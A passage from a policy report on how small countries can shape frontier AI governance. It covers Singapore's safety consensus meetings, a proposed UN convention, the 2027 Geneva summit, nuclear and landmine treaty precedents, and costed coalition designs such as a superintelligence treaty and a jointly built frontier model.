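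Each country that takes part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) can nominate one member of the report's advisory panel, so Ireland and Rwanda have as many seats as India. The report also gives small governments an account of the risks that doesn't come from the companies selling the models. It can't do much more on its own, because although it cites many developers' safety frameworks, no developer has to respond to what the experts write about them.

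Support for the International AI Safety Report has weakened slightly. The organisers of Singapore's safety conferences counted 33 governments behind it in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The higher figure probably includes the EU, the UN and the OECD group of mostly rich countries, so the report may have lost only one country. The loss still matters because that country is the United States, which declined to back the 2026 edition.

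### Singapore's meetings of scientists

Singapore held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025, two months after the Paris summit. Many of the researchers were already in the city for a large machine-learning conference that week. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, government testers from Britain, Japan and South Korea, and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The physicist Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left a "misimpression" of disagreement about AI safety and that Singapore was clever to correct it.

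*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains how the organisers made agreement easier. A committee of eight scientists wrote a draft based on existing research agendas, and participants commented on it over several rounds. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator. Everyone spoke as an individual, so no company or ministry had to approve the text. The group also left out policy research, which would have raised the question of who should regulate whom.

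The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sets out a long, agreed list of research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Its most useful idea for a small country acting as a broker is "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that competitors gain from sharing. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete, but they share information about aviation safety. In AI, these areas might include methods for evaluating risks and for verifying that others keep their promises.

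The second meeting, in May 2026, brought people from 13 countries. Its list of contributors includes staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the Chinese contributors in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes. That is progress, because those companies decide what their models do. The list does not include DeepSeek or any US federal agency. This time the group also wrote ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Several developers described their own practices for the principles, which are therefore more likely to become procedures than a list of research topics is.

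Singapore's own account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, calls the first consensus a significant international milestone. That description is fair because American and Chinese experts both accepted the text, but it is hard to find a company that changed a budget or a release because of it. Speakers at other meetings cite it. At a panel in Delhi, the former US diplomat Eileen Donahoe named it and the International AI Safety Report as foundations for further work, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

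*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better research will therefore not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use it. This approach is limited because a meeting that excludes policy can do little to change those incentives.

Scientists from both countries would also have kept talking without Singapore. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and senior Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao had been meeting since 2023 in a private series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Singapore added developers and government testers to the discussion and gave the result a government's backing.

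Singapore also works with other small states. The *AI Playbook for Small States*, its joint project with Rwanda, mostly helps governments adopt AI and cope with its effects at home. Frontier developers don't need to read it, but the project gives Singapore regular contact with the Forum of Small States.

### The proposal for a UN convention

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also suggested a new institution to set common technical standards, and called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems. He thought it was too late to halt development because the superpowers are rivals and companies have so much money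 at stake.

A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and countries negotiate specific obligations later. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, contained no binding limits on emissions for individual countries. The Kyoto Protocol added some in 1997 and entered into force in 2005, thirteen years after the convention was signed. If governments signed an AI convention in 2028 and moved at the same pace, its first binding limits would take effect in 2041.

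Early support came mostly from governments without a frontier developer. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar call in the same UN debate. That week more than 20 countries and the EU also signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway for binding government oversight of frontier models, and Singapore joined it. The United States is the obvious obstacle. In September 2025 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Even Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit, is lukewarm. Its communications minister, Albert Rösti, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI was positive if "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

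Small states could probably get the negotiations started. The Forum's 108 members, voting together, would be a majority of the General Assembly's 193, though short of the 129 votes needed for two-thirds. But no vote there can bind the United States or China. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan has cited the law of the sea as a precedent. Those talks took nine years and ended in 1982, and another Singaporean diplomat, Tommy Koh, presided over the last stage. The United States has never ratified the convention but follows much of it in practice. An AI convention might also influence countries that don't ratify it, though AI models change faster than the rules on ships' passage.

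Singapore has also been asking for several things at once. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that two days before Balakrishnan's speech, another minister, Tan Kiat How, named evaluation, incident reporting and communication as common ground. *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (CNA, 2026) reports that in October Balakrishnan called for a compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community. These ideas are compatible, but a developer that wanted to help wouldn't know which decision Singapore wanted from it first. Incident reporting looks the most promising, because it is narrow and every developer can learn from the others' accidents.

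### Switzerland's plans for June 2027

Geneva will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the UAE will follow in 2028. The Swiss government prepared its bid closely with India and said in January 2026 that it was willing to host (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute money but may not influence the agenda or the political results (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). This rule is sensible because the richest potential sponsors are the companies under discussion.

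The Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations. She ran CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience getting governments to agree on a technical project. Switzerland also has some experience speaking for other countries. In July 2026, Rösti did so for about 40 of them at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

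The weakness of the 2027 Geneva AI summit is its agenda. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a framework that is deliberately open to new developments, but it doesn't name a decision that any developer or government should make in Geneva. Switzerland also wants to present itself as an innovative location for AI companies, according to SATW's *Geneva as a stage*. It may therefore hesitate to ask awkward questions of companies it hopes will invest there.

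Switzerland still has time to choose a narrower aim for the Geneva summit, and the government plans a series of preparatory events. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) records that a roundtable in April 2026 recommended tools that remain useful after the summit. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the results of the earlier summits. A simple way to do so would be to ask all twenty Seoul signatories for a short account of how they have kept their promises, and to publish the answers, including any refusals, on the first morning. This would give companies with nothing to report a reason to act by June.

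### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began asking the UN to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Ireland had fewer than three million people at the time and no nuclear weapons of its own.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Aiken proposes a committee to study the danger. The key paragraph gets 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstain, and Aiken withdraws the draft. |
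| 1959 | A new Irish resolution passes. The United States votes for it and the Soviet Union abstains. |
| 1960 | A stronger version passes. The Soviet Union votes for it and the United States abstains. |
| 1961 | The General Assembly adopts a third resolution unanimously. |
| 1965 | The United States and the Soviet Union each propose a draft treaty. |
| 1968 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, and Aiken is the first to sign in Moscow. |
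| 1970 | The treaty enters into force. |

Aiken kept to one request and changed the wording until both sides could accept it. The main difficulty was that the United States wanted to keep its nuclear weapons in allied European countries. The 1961 text therefore asked nuclear powers not to hand control of their weapons to other countries, which allowed American weapons in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to make or acquire any. The first two articles of the treaty contain essentially the same bargain.

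The great powers came to want a treaty for their own reasons. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China did so in 1964, and American officials feared that many others would follow. The Soviet Union was particularly worried about a West German bomb. The treaty also required little of the two superpowers, which promised to negotiate about disarmament but could keep their arsenals. They might well have written a similar treaty without Ireland, so Ireland's influence is clearest in the agreed wording. Still, that wording was available when the powers needed it, seven years after the first draft.

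An AI agreement would be easier to reach if it resembled the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China would both lose if terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon, so they might agree to keep models with that ability away from outsiders. They would give up far more by promising to slow their own development. However, a small country could be one of the outsiders denied access. The treaty at least promised countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for not acquiring them, and a small country that brokers an AI agreement should ask for something similar from the start.

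### When the United States and China talk directly

The United States and China may not need a small country to broker talks between them. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the presidents had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

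A small country that hopes to mediate between presidents may gain little influence by hosting talks. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed without a Swiss draft, at a meeting in Peru, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Direct talks between presidents still leave open what counts as an incident and which facts a report should contain, and officials may distrust any definition the other side writes. The companies that would have to detect and report incidents weren't party to the agreement. A small country can gather engineers from both sides to test a reporting form on past accidents and give the result to both governments. This saves the governments some months if the official dialogue succeeds, and the engineers may be able to keep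 meeting even if it breaks down over tariffs or Taiwan.

Balakrishnan welcomed the talks between Trump and Xi but admitted that the guardrails so far were thin. That seems the right attitude for a potential broker, because a country that presents its own forum as a rival to the official channel will probably lose both powers' cooperation. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the larger meetings, at least, are not bringing the two countries closer.

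### How to move one decision

Incident reporting makes a good example because so much of the groundwork exists. At the Delhi panel the head of the OECD, Mathias Cormann, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to build, and Digital Watch notes that 25 organisations in nine countries already report under a voluntary code that the G7 countries started. A host with modest means could go about it like this:

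1. **Choose one decision and find out who makes it.** For example, six developers, two of them Chinese, would tell one another within 72 hours when an AI agent breaks into an outside system during a test. The heads of safety would probably decide this, with their lawyers.
2. **Write down what happens now.** If three of the developers already tell each other informally, the host can't later take credit for that.
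3. **Ask each company in private what would stop it.** Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government within two days, so American developers won't want to share details that attackers could use. The notice might describe the type of failure and leave out the technique.
4. **Get the acceptances before announcing a date.** Once a minister has promised a summit, guests can demand changes in exchange for coming.
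5. **Send a one-page draft a month ahead.** It should contain the promise, the name of the person responsible at each company and a date.
6. **Hold the meeting, and keep it small.** Ministers can come on the last day.
7. **Check a year later.** The host asks each company how many notices it sent and what the others changed after reading them, then publishes as much as the companies allow.

The meeting should be small and the request narrow, because each additional participant or promise makes unanimous agreement less likely. If each of six companies has an independent 90% chance of accepting a promise, there is a 53% chance that all six accept it. With three such promises, the chance that all six accept all three falls to 15%. At a conference of 170 countries, even if each were 99% likely to accept a sentence, the chance of unanimity would be only 18%. In practice, large conferences seldom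 fail outright, because diplomats weaken the text until nobody objects.

The host can see most failures coming well before the closing ceremony. If other ministries start adding topics to the agenda, the host should give them a separate event. A draft sentence that begins with "we encourage stakeholders" commits nobody to anything, so the host should replace "stakeholders" with a company's name or delete the sentence. Absent developers are the most serious problem. If only two of the six will send someone who can make the decision, it is better to postpone the meeting and work with those two than to invite ambassadors in the others' place.

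## Building a coalition of countries

Members of a coalition commit to act together, so a developer or a great power has to deal with all of them at once. A country that only hosts a meeting depends on its guests' goodwill once the meeting ends. Governments may want an AI coalition to restrain dangerous development, to build a frontier model of their own, or to buy AI together so that no single supplier can dictate terms. The purpose determines who must join, what members have to give up, and how easily the United States or China can break the group up.

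### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, whose plan Leicht considers impossible to win support for, have drafted an agreement to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. It is meant to start without either of them, and to work alongside a system for inspecting AI research. It would operate like this:

1. Members restrict exports of AI chips and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
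2. They agree in advance which kinds of AI research cross a red line, and which penalty follows.
3. If a country outside the inspection system crosses a line, all members impose the penalty together, so that it can't retaliate against one of them alone.
4. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation.
5. In the extreme case, members treat the research as an imminent armed attack and may claim a right of self-defence.

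The agreement takes effect only when its members account for at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, signing places little burden on countries and provokes nobody. Afterwards, each new member increases the disadvantage of staying out. Conjecture and ControlAI hope the United States or China will eventually join to undermine the other.

In Scher and colleagues' design, the United States and China instead found the agreement and are at first the only members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join later. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that even a joint American and Chinese halt would probably last only a couple of years without enforcement in other countries. Other countries therefore matter in both designs, but Scher and colleagues give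 them little say over the terms. Scher and colleagues' design is much simpler if the United States and China want a halt, but if they don't, only a coalition of other countries can put pressure on them.

### Which countries would reach 20%

In 2025 the world's GDP was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, and its population about 8.2 billion. The coalition would need $23 trillion and 1.65 billion people. These are rounded shares for some possible groups:

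| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU and UK | 21% | 6% | No |
| EU, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |

Rich countries pass the GDP test easily, but without the United States they together have only about 13% of the world's people. India alone has 18%. A coalition without India therefore needs several large developing countries, whose governments mostly want more AI for their economies.

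A country of five million people adds 0.06% of the world's population, so it would take about 330 of them to pass that test. If its GDP is $500 billion, it adds 0.4% of world output. Its signature will almost never be the one that brings the agreement into effect. A treaty can instead take effect once a set number of countries ratify it, whatever their size, as the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines did after 40 ratifications. A small country that joins the negotiations should ask for a similar threshold alongside the economic test.

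Small EU members also have influence because EU sanctions need a unanimous vote. Estonia alone could block sanctions by a bloc that produces 18% of the world's GDP. This makes Estonia important to the coalition, but also an easy target for anyone who wants to stop the coalition.

### When a member would leave

A rational member stays in a coalition as long as:

benefit it would lose by leaving + penalty for leaving > what Washington or Beijing offers it alone

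The offer can be a favour, such as investment, or the end of a threat. In the earlier example of American retaliation, a 10% tariff cost a small country $500 million a year, so an offer to lift the tariff is worth that much to the country.

A treaty that restrains AI development gives a small country little reason to stay in the coalition apart from the penalty for leaving. If the treaty prevents a catastrophe, it protects every country, including those that left. A country of five million people also barely weakens the coalition by leaving, so it loses almost none of that protection.

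Replying to critics online, one of the drafters conceded that the first version of the agreement did not address offers to individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. Such penalties could deter small members. Norway sells far more to the EU than to the United States, so it has more to fear from a European embargo than from an American tariff. But Norway might reasonably doubt that the other members would impose an embargo, since they would be punishing a friendly neighbour and losing trade themselves.

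The drafter also answered that tariff relief won't tempt leaders who are convinced that superintelligence would at best end their state's independence. That is true, but an election can replace such leaders, and no government has yet accepted burdens close to those in this treaty.

Critics also argued that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous losses to get it first. The drafter agreed, and said this was why the agreement included a right of self-defence. The trade figures support the critics. The United States sells the EU and India roughly $700 billion of goods and services a year, a little over 2% of its GDP. Five American companies planned capital investments of up to $828 billion in 2026. A country that lets its companies bet that much on AI might well tolerate losing those exports, at least for a few years.

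The self-defence clause does not help a small country. Iceland, for example, has no army, and signing would expose it to some risk of conflict with a nuclear power. Joining the Finnish and Norwegian declaration on government oversight would be safer, though it would put far less pressure on anyone.

### Building a frontier model together

Days after the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, itemised what it would cost a group of democracies to build a frontier developer of their own:

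| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including the shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
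| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht is confident only about the order of magnitude of his cost estimate. His estimate of $3 billion for electricity over the whole project looks too low, since using five gigawatts continuously at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Correcting it would hardly change the total.

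Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on to join, because they need American security guarantees. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand would be offered cooperation. Countries outside the core could pay for guaranteed access at one level below that of members, without full voting rights. A small country outside the EU might therefore end up paying in advance for access instead of becoming a full member.

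Suppose that a country with a GDP of $500 billion joined the three founders as a full member, and that all four shared the cost by GDP:

$0.5 trillion ÷ $25.7 trillion × $500 billion ≈ $9.7 billion

That is $2.4 billion a year, or 0.5% of its GDP, enough to pay for about 120 testing institutes at $20 million each. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined too, the bill would fall to $7 billion. Estonia, whose economy is less than a tenth as large, would owe about $0.9 billion. In the 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June (Reed, 2026), Leicht expected the total cost to rise by about $100 billion every six months. By December 2026 it would be close to $600 billion, and the first country's share would be nearly $12 billion.

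Unlike safety, a share in a company is something a member loses by leaving. Suppose that the finished developer would be worth $1 trillion and has a 30% chance of success. The country's 1.9% share is then worth $5.8 billion on average. Its temptation to leave depends on how much it has already paid:

| Paid so far | Still to pay | Value of staying | Offer that would tempt it to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
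| Nothing | $9.7 billion | –$3.9 billion | None needed |
| Half | $4.9 billion | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Everything | Nothing | $5.8 billion | More than $5.8 billion |

The table includes only money, and a government that fears another cut-off would put a higher value on having its own supply. Still, the table shows why Leicht wants members to hand over most of their contribution early, in a form that a defector can't reclaim. He expects the United States to offer individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls, and sees Britain as the obvious target. A small country would be much cheaper to win over. Early payment solves the problem of defection by moving every member quickly to the last row, but each treasury has to sign while it is still in the first row, and Leicht doubts that any would.

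*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. Much of its case rests on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of using it. An article on the OECD's AI site compares training a model to writing a book, and using it to printing copies. Each country can run the model for itself, but training costs the same however many people use it, so it makes sense to share that cost. Small countries gain the most from sharing because none of them could pay for training alone.

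Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and its chip cluster $20.6 billion. These sums are far below Leicht's because they cover one run and one cluster, not years of experiments, staff and politics. The blueprint also relies on five large European computing centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together they would have about a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary. Brookings now expects the first centre around mid-2028.

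Abecassis and colleagues answer that a joint project could bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, but concede that both companies' models performed below the frontier. Leicht replies that if a much better method exists, a developer with more chips will probably find it first. His argument is more convincing. The blueprint's figures on talent are also weaker than they look. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but the 87 include people who settled in California long ago.

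If the project succeeded, its members would influence a frontier model more directly than by any other route, because they would own it. A small member would still have little influence. Leicht wants governments to stay out of technical decisions and to communicate with the company through senior officials, and a country that provides 1.9% of the money would have one such official among many. It is also unclear whether another developer would make AI safer. A company that is racing to catch up has a strong incentive to test less, and its progress might make American companies hurry. Abecassis and colleagues think that caution could be profitable, because hospitals and banks want more reliable AI than anyone sells today.

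guywj objects that Leicht's honest price tag may become an excuse for doing nothing. That would be a pity, because countries can share much cheaper things than a frontier developer.

### Buying and equipping together

In the Brookings plan for "modular sovereignty", countries pool only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets. Each country still controls how it uses AI in its own hospitals, factories and offices. The plan concentrates on AI in industry and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant and buyers may refuse a Chinese supplier on security grounds.

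This would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, more than today's public programmes could provide. The Brookings proposal therefore relies heavily on governments as customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6% of GDP. If they committed 1% of that to the coalition's products, they would spend €20 billion a year, twice the maximum total funding in the EU's tender for computing centres. At the same rate, a country with a GDP of $500 billion would commit $680 million a year from existing budgets. World trade rules limit how far governments can favour each other's suppliers, though Brookings thinks security exceptions leave some room.

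The plan discourages defection better than the others do. A member that stops contributing loses subsidised compute, shared models and the right to compete for other members' contracts. Members can also work with American and Chinese companies, provided they don't divert shared assets or endanger the coalition's security, so the US government has little to offer them for leaving that they don't already have.

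Small countries would also get fairly good terms. Access would depend on contributions, which could be energy, data, technology or purchase orders as well as cash. Iceland could bring electricity and Estonia its digital public services. Major decisions would need a supermajority, which would prevent a big member from dominating or a small one from holding out for a better deal.

Brookings warns against repeating Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Airbus, by contrast, succeeded because one company was responsible for delivering aeroplanes that airlines had ordered.

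Joint buying would mostly secure access and help countries cope with AI's effects. It could also shape development if every member put the same safety condition in its contracts. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer changed its model rather than leave a market of at least 30 million people. Switzerland, Norway, Singapore, New Zealand and Israel together have about 36 million people. But if public contracts bring in only a fifth of the developer's profit there, those contracts give the countries only as much leverage as a market of about seven million people. The five would then have to extend the condition to all customers by law or find a larger partner.

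### Pax Silica and its rivals

The United States and China lead the largest coalitions today. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models, had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings. Singapore and Israel signed early, and the EU joined in late June after initial opposition from France. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both coalitions.

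Brookings also describes a letter that the US State Department drafted to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. Reuters reported the draft on 14 August but could not establish whether the department would send it. The draft describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment that countries can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". China's organisation was the likely target, but the draft doesn't name it, and the wording could cover a purely European or Asian project.

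If Washington did enforce such a rule, members could no longer belong to both groups, and the Brookings plan would lose its main strength. Brookings advises countries to work inside Pax Silica where interests coincide and alongside it elsewhere. For a country of five or ten million people, what the coalition works on matters a great deal. American officials could easily call a second chip alliance duplicative, but they would find it harder to say that about a group that compares safety test results.

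### What Canada and the EU agreed in Montréal

Canada and the EU have gone furthest in building something of their own. At their summit on 29 and 30 October 2026, they launched an "Alliance for the Future", and they are discussing whether Canada should become the EU's first associate member. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), they promise to work together on cloud services, computing power, data and models.

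Most of the planned digital alliance between Europe and Canada has yet to be put in place. *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) found that only three of the technology measures had moved beyond proposals: a digital trade agreement (not yet in force), an agreement between competition authorities, and Canada's entry into the European supercomputing network. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called this "access to a compute power no one can build alone" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

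JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, less than 1% of what Leicht's project would need. The whole network has 14 supercomputers, 38 participating countries and a budget of €8.2 billion, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). Leicht told reporters that, with the United States building gigawatt-scale clusters, no cooperation would help without "massive buildouts". He is right if the aim is a frontier model, but the network is still useful for research and gives small members access to machines they couldn't afford.

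Scott reports that Canada and the EU will work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments. This is the least noticed part of their alliance, but it may matter most to frontier developers. If it happens, a developer could satisfy both with one assessment, and would have more reason to take it seriously. Other countries might be able to join. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes the alliance as open to a "variable geometry" of like-minded nations, meaning that different countries can take part in different projects.

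Britain has similar ambitions. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but insisted this would not weaken its ties with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada work together to put AI to practical use, which concerns access to AI and its effects at home. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should lead because other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. Small countries don't belong to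 the G20, but its hosts often invite some, including Singapore, as guests.

### Can middle powers act together at all?

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Gideon Rachman, a columnist at the Financial Times, are sceptical of middle-power coalitions, with good reason. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, and Estonia has more to fear from Russia than from losing access to an AI model. Even inside the EU, governments compete over who will host computing centres and whose company will lead. Brookings notes that a €20 billion ambition for the largest centres shrank within 18 months to at most €10 billion of public money.

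Countries that disagree about Russia, trade and taxes can still form a coalition around one common rule, and those that dislike the rule can stay out. This makes narrow agreements on testing or purchasing much easier to defend, because they can start with a few members and survive if one leaves. It doesn't make Leicht's project workable, because that needs years of unity and half a trillion dollars.

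### The mine ban

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government back in 14 months to sign a ban on antipersonnel landmines. UN talks had stalled because they required consensus, so supporters of a ban negotiated outside the UN. Austria wrote the drafts, Belgium hosted a preparatory conference, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

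The treaty nevertheless seems to have affected some countries that never joined. China cut its stockpile from an estimated 110 million mines to fewer than five million. The United States made no more of them after 1997 and hardly used any for decades. It had already stopped exporting them in 1992, so the treaty didn't cause that change. The legal trade almost disappeared. More than 50 countries had once produced these mines, but only about a dozen still did or kept the right to.

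The Mine Ban Treaty's effect had limits. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, which had no penalty for leaving, because they feared a Russian attack and valued having mines more than upholding the norm against them. Four of these five countries have fewer than six million people.

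AI is a harder case than landmines because most members of an AI coalition would have no frontier models to give up, whereas the countries that signed the mine ban gave up weapons of their own. Great powers could also replace mines with other weapons fairly easily, but they have no substitute for frontier AI. Still, the treaty took away most of the mine makers' foreign customers, and an AI coalition could do something similar. If a hundred countries refused to buy models that no outsider had tested before release, a developer might arrange the tests even if its own government hadn't joined the coalition.

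### What small members supply

Austria had about eight million people when it drafted the mine ban, and a small country can also draft an AI agreement. Employing five lawyers and testers for a year would cost about $1.25 million at the rates assumed earlier for a national institute, compared with $9.7 billion for a share in Leicht's developer. Drafting the agreement may give the country influence far out of proportion to its GDP. The drafters should settle early what the agreement counts, who may join later and what happens to members that leave.

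A small country can also supply a chair or a referee. Someone has to decide whether a developer's test was good enough or whether a member has broken its promise, and if a large country decides, the others will suspect it of protecting its own companies. A small country attracts less suspicion but is easier to intimidate. Members couldn't rely on a ruling that Washington could change by threatening one country of five million people with tariffs. A panel of five people from five small countries, deciding by majority, would be safer because anyone seeking a particular ruling would need three votes.

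Canada and the EU have already said they want to recognise each other's safety assessments, and they will need rules for what counts as an assessment. An institute in Norway or Singapore could send them draft rules, with a worked example on an open-weight model, without waiting for an invitation. This work won't create a coalition that larger countries don't want.

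## Choosing a mix of routes for a given country

A small country could test models, host a data centre, hold meetings and draft rules for a coalition, but the same few dozen experts would have to do most of the work. Its government has to choose among these routes before it knows how fast AI will advance or how freely the United States will share the best models.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

In the October 2026 article for Carnegie, Winter-Levy sorts the possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, which is the best models' lead over cheap or open ones.

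| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that rivals can't easily copy. More compute keeps bringing large gains, and developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. American security agencies then push to limit who gets the best models. For some countries, the best protection is a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. An early example of this world came in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign users less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

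Judging by their names, the other scenarios would call for different priorities. In Tiered Access, the best models would still be scarce, but a government would have time to meet the security standards required of trusted customers. In Transform or Die, anyone could get a strong model, so adoption would matter most, and countries would fall behind if their offices and companies changed too slowly. Adoption would also matter most in Adopt for Advantage, but a country would have time to learn from others' mistakes first.

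Winter-Levy thinks supply-chain leverage is useful in almost all of these futures. Where the right choice isn't clear, governments should keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. The article cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a big bet that succeeded. That example was chosen with hindsight, so a government can't tell from it how many similar bets failed.

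For a country of five or ten million people, the advice about leverage holds only if it has a product that meets the conditions for a credible niche. Suppose it does, and has to divide its money between that niche and adopting AI at home. These invented scores, out of ten, show how well each choice would work:

| Spending | Chokepoint World | Tiered Access | Transform or Die | Adopt for Advantage |
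|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on adoption | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| All on leverage | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Half on each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

If fast and slow progress are equally likely, putting everything into adoption has the best average score when the chance of a large premium is below about 45%. Putting everything into leverage is best above 75%, and the even split is best in between. The even split is also the safest choice, because it never scores more than three points below the best option, while putting everything into either route can score six points below it.

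### Where AI stands now

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, more than quadrupling each year. The calculation uses data from METR, an organisation that compares AI agents with skilled people on the same tasks.

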